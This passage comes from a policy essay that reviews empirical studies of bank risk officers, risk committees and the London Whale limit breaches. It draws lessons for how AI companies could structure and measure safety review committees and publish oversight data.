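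During the financial crisis in 2007 and 2008, banks that had scored one standard deviation higher in 2005 and 2006 had about 11 per cent less tail risk, as well as fewer bad loans and higher profits. Ellul and Yerramilli warn against relying on the exact sizes of these effects, and not every result held up in their checks. For example, banks with high scores seemed to hold fewer risky mortgage securities, but that link disappeared once the analysis controlled more flexibly for bank size.

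They also tried to separate the officer's power, measured by pay, from the quality of the committee. During the crisis, lower tail risk and fewer bad loans were associated mainly with experienced, active committees, and higher profits with well-paid officers. Over the longer period, neither pay nor committee quality was clearly linked to tail risk when they compared each bank with itself. A company therefore can't conclude from this study that raising its risk officer's pay would make it safer. High pay is probably a sign that colleagues already take the officer seriously.

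### Do cautious banks simply hire strong risk officers?

A cautious bank may take fewer risks and also appoint a powerful risk officer, in which case the officer might contribute nothing to the lower risk. Comparing each bank with itself over time accounts for lasting differences in caution, but not for a bank that becomes more cautious one year and both cuts its risks and promotes its risk officer.

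To get around this, Ellul and Yerramilli looked for changes that a bank had not chosen for itself. Scores rose across the industry between 1998 and 2000, after a financial crisis in Russia. For each bank, they used the average rise at other banks of similar size to predict the bank's own score in later years, and found that higher predicted scores went with lower risk. One bank's choices should have little effect on how much its peers' scores rose, so this is better evidence that strong oversight reduces risk.

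The method doesn't rule out every other explanation. In 1999 Congress loosened the limits on what banks could do, which may have changed the risks of large and small banks in different ways, regardless of any changes to their risk officers. Ellul and Yerramilli think both that strong oversight reduces risk and that cautious banks choose strong oversight. They claim only that changes in caution can't explain the whole result. They also found that the banks with the largest losses in 1998 had weaker oversight afterwards and did not strengthen it more than other banks did. This gives the sceptics some support, because it suggests that a bank's attitude to risk is quite hard to change, even after large losses.

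The chief risk officer's reporting line may also matter. In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) studied up to 372 US banks and found that those whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board performed better in 2007 and 2008. An officer who reports to the board can raise a problem with the directors without the chief executive's permission. But the study measured performance by share returns and return on equity, so it is weaker evidence about risk. Chief executives who accept this arrangement may also be unusual in other ways that could explain the result.

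Written limits on risk may also help. *Risk governance*, a study in Cranfield University's repository, linked boards' practices for setting how much risk a bank may take (its "risk appetite") to both performance and tail risk. Such limits resemble the thresholds in an AI company's safety framework, although a bank can measure its loans and trades far more precisely than anyone can measure a model's abilities.

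### Risk officers who favoured risk

*The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) examined banks' use of derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a share price or a company's ability to pay its debts. According to a University of Toronto article about the research, the study covered the holdings of the 157 largest US banks between 1995 and 2010. Banks with a chief risk officer made substantially more use of the riskiest kinds, including credit derivatives, but not of safer, older kinds such as futures.

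The risk managers' own goals are part of the explanation. They had lost influence in the booming 1990s, when few people feared a catastrophe, so they began to present themselves as people who could raise profits. They sought the highest return for a given amount of risk, and the new derivatives looked like a good way to get it. According to the American Sociological Association, officers saw derivatives as tools for taking as much risk as the rules allowed. *Risk Management at Crunch Time*, by Mikes, describes a similar tension between risk officers' roles as compliance enforcers and as "business partners".

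Pernell, Jung and Dobbin suggest that once a bank had appointed a senior person to manage risk, the managers of its trading desks policed themselves less, an effect they call "organizational licensing". Schuett and colleagues worried about the same effect with AI ethics boards.

These mechanisms are plausible, but data on holdings can't show what a trading manager was thinking. Banks that planned to expand into complex derivatives also had good reason to appoint a risk officer first. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with larger derivatives businesses scored higher on their index.

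The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin asked whether a bank had a risk officer, while Ellul and Yerramilli also asked how senior the officer was and how good the committee was. The studies also measured different outcomes, and a bank can hold more derivatives and still have smaller falls in its share price if it manages them well. Ellul and Yerramilli found no clear link between a bank's pre-crisis score and the amount of derivatives it held for trading during the crisis. Still, an officer with high rank and a seat near the chief executive could use that influence to argue for more risk. An AI company that judges its safety staff by how many launches they make possible would give them much the same reason to do so.

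### What happened when Congress required committees

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave researchers a better way to test for cause and effect, because it forced some banks to add reviewers they had not chosen to have. Listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets needed a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion also needed a chief risk officer. Banks had until 2015 to comply. (Congress raised the threshold for committees to $50 billion in 2018.)

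Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, compared banks that had to add a committee with large banks that already had one. Risk fell at both groups after the law passed, and it fell no further at the banks that added committees, so the drop can't be credited to the new committees.

A second comparison, between banks just above and just below the $10 billion threshold, also found no effect. The final version of the study ran 120 statistical tests on data up to 2018. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023), a summary by the researchers, reports significantly lower risk in 3 per cent of the tests and significantly higher risk in 14 per cent. At the usual significance level, chance alone would produce about 2.5 per cent in each direction.

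In the study's 2019 version, only 14 banks had to add a committee and only four had to add a risk officer, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. Risk appeared to rise at those four banks after they appointed an officer, but four is too few to prove much. The same law also introduced stress tests and other rules, which may have obscured any effect the committees had. Even so, the study is strong evidence against expecting a large benefit from legally requiring a committee.

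Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, partly explain this. They also found no reduction in risk at banks that added a committee because of the law. Banks that had set one up voluntarily had lower risk, especially when the committee's members had more expertise. When half the members of a voluntary committee had relevant experience or training, instead of none, the bank's share of bad loans was a quarter of a percentage point lower, which is a large difference given that the average in 2006 was half a point.

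Banks that set up risk committees voluntarily had less tail risk but more volatile share prices overall. Among large banks in the 2007–08 crisis, those with a risk committee did no better than those without, which seems at odds with Ellul and Yerramilli's results. This may again be because their index mostly measures the standing of the risk officer, while Stulz and colleagues tested whether a committee existed or had expert members.

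Stulz and colleagues argue that a risk committee is useful mainly at large, complicated banks, whose directors can't judge the risks from ordinary accounts, and that a simple bank forced to have one gains little. They also point out that better oversight could make directors comfortable with taking more risk. That may be reasonable for shareholders, who receive the profits, but it is less reassuring for people who would suffer from an AI company's mistakes and own no shares in it.

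The researchers interviewed the chairs of 14 bank risk committees in 2017 and concluded that the committees were not rubber stamps. The chairs regularly spoke to the chief risk officer without the chief executive, a good sign because it gave them their own source of information. But they were describing their own work. They rated how often they disagreed with management over risk policy at 1.7, on a scale where 1 meant never. Like a research board's high approval rate, this low score could mean that managers brought only sensible proposals or that the committees rarely objected.

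The chairs also said that their committees spent a little over half of their meeting time on regulatory matters, such as preparing for inspections. AI companies now have to comply with laws in California and the EU, so their committees could end up spending as much time checking that documents meet a legal standard. That would leave them less time to ask whether a model is dangerous.

### JPMorgan's 330 breaches

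In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on large credit derivatives positions built up by its London office, known as the "London Whale" trades. Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) pointed out that the bank had both a chief risk officer and a board risk committee at the time.

*JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that the unit behind the trades breached its risk limits and warning levels more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012. The bank's systems recorded the breaches, but managers then excused them, disputed the measurements or raised the limits.

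In January, the trades helped push the whole bank over its limit for value at risk, an estimate of how much it could lose on a bad day. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, was among those who approved a temporary increase in the limit from $125 million to $140 million. Later that month, the unit switched to a new way of calculating value at risk, which roughly halved the unit's figure. The breach ended, but the traders kept adding to their positions.

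The old method may have overstated the risk, which was a respectable argument for the switch. But JPMorgan's internal investigation later found that the new method relied on staff copying numbers between spreadsheets by hand, and that one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. This made the trades look less risky than they were. In late February, another measure showed that the unit could lose $6.3 billion over a year. A risk manager in the unit dismissed the figures as "garbage", but they turned out to be very close to the final loss.

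Limits sometimes need to change, and a manager who responds to each breach separately may have a decent reason every time. The pattern is much easier to see when somebody counts the breaches and checks how many ended because the traders reduced their risk. The bank could also have kept calculating the old measure for six months after it adopted the new one. Directors would then have seen two figures, one about twice the other, and could have asked why.

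Anthropic's July 2026 revision of its threshold for automated research raises a similar question. Unlike JPMorgan in January 2012, Anthropic published its reasons, and there is no sign of a comparable error. Still, reporting the result under both the old and new definitions for a while would have made it easier to tell whether the revision affected the result.

### Effective challenge

In 2011, a year before the London Whale losses, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. It covers the mathematical models that banks use to price loans or estimate losses, and it calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's weaknesses and get them fixed. According to the guidance, this depends on the reviewers' incentives,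 competence and influence.

Reviewers have good incentives if they are separate from the people who built the model and if their pay and the company's culture reward them for finding problems. They are competent if they know enough to understand the model. Their influence comes from explicit authority, standing within the company and support from senior managers. A weakness in any of the three can spoil the review, for example if everyone ignores an independent expert or if a powerful committee can't follow the mathematics.

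JPMorgan, for example, had a separate group to review models, with some independence and the right to withhold approval. But the bank's internal investigation found evidence that the group had sped up its review of a new value-at-risk model under pressure from the trading unit, and may have been readier to overlook flaws as a result. The group approved the model even though it ran on hand-copied spreadsheets.

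Effective challenge was a supervisory expectation rather than a law, but bank examiners could criticise a bank that fell short, which gave it more force than a company's own promise. In October 2025 the Comptroller's office softened the expectation for community banks, telling them that they could adapt the guidance to their size and need not recheck every model each year.

The three conditions of competence, influence and incentives fit the bank studies fairly well. The committee's experience measures its competence, and the risk officer's rank and pay roughly measure influence. Reporting to the board improves the officer's incentives by making the officer less dependent on the chief executive. But nobody has tested all three conditions together, and the risk officers studied by Pernell, Jung and Dobbin show that influential experts can still pursue the wrong goal.

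### Would the same features work at AI companies?

Bank data are a reasonable starting point for AI companies, but the numbers don't carry over. A company can't use a 13 per cent reduction in tail risk at a bank to estimate how far a strong safety officer would reduce the chance that someone uses a model to build a weapon.

One problem is that serious AI failures are rare and few companies build the most powerful models. Suppose there are six such companies, three with strong committees, each with a 5 per cent chance of a serious incident per year, and three with weak committees, each with a 10 per cent chance. After ten years, the expected number of incidents is 1.5 in the first group and 3 in the second. Even though strong committees halve the risk in this example, there is still about a 31 per cent chance that the companies with them have had at least as many incidents as the others. Ellul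 and Yerramilli, by contrast, had 72 banks and new data on each bank's bad days every year.

AI companies also change faster than banks do. Anthropic revises its safety policy too often for a researcher to study one set of rules over ten years.

Share prices would also measure the wrong thing. A bank's shareholders lose money when its loans go bad, although depositors and taxpayers may lose too. If a criminal uses an AI model to attack a hospital, most of the harm falls on the patients, and the developer's shares may hardly move. A committee that steered the company away from lawsuits could protect shareholders very well and do little for anybody else.

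Some of the bank evidence probably applies to AI companies, because it concerns people working in organisations rather than loans. Traders and AI product teams both have reasons to find fault with a limit that blocks them, and directors in either industry can be too inexperienced to notice this. Compulsory committees have had weak results in banking, so adding one to SB 53 might achieve little by itself, even if the law specified expert members, as Dodd-Frank did.

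No study seems to have yet measured whether AI review committees reduce harm. Stanford's survey of researchers who went through its ethics review comes closest, but it measured changes to their projects, not harm.

### What AI companies would need to publish

A researcher could already build part of Ellul and Yerramilli's index for a publicly traded AI company, since its filings should show whether a safety officer is among the best-paid executives. The researcher would need much more data to measure a committee's effect.

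| Information | Question it would help to answer |
|---|---|
| Members' expertise, hours, pay and reporting lines | Do better-placed reviewers get different results? |
| Each project's risk rating before review | Did the committee simply receive safer projects? |
| The reviewers' first conclusion and the final decision | How often did managers follow the advice? |
| Changes to safeguards, listed separately from changes to documents | Did the review alter the product? |
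| Every breach of a threshold and how it ended | Did the company reduce the risk, excuse the breach or move the threshold? |
| Faults and near misses after launch, including in projects that skipped full review | Did review prevent problems? |

Companies would have to define these terms the same way, or a firm that recorded every small fault would look worse than one that recorded almost none. An outside body could hold the confidential details and publish totals if it had enough access to check that the records were complete.

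Near misses are especially useful as data because they are much more common than disasters. Anthropic's missing filters and OpenAI's unmonitored training runs may have caused no harm, but in both cases safeguards had failed. A committee that halves the number of such failures probably lowers the risk of a catastrophe, though not necessarily by half.

A company with many ordinary projects could also run an experiment. Suppose Microsoft took 2,400 of its lower-risk generative AI cases and randomly chose half for thorough human review, while the rest went through the usual automated process. Suppose 7 per cent of the human-reviewed cases later needed a safety fix, compared with 10 per cent of the others, a difference of 36 cases. If the human review had no effect, a gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. Random selection would also rule out the explanation that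 more careful teams had asked for more review.

The experiment would measure whether review improves ordinary products, which no AI company has published so far. It would not show whether the same reviewers could stop a chief executive from launching a dangerous flagship model. It would also be unfair to leave risky projects in the lightly reviewed group for the sake of the data.
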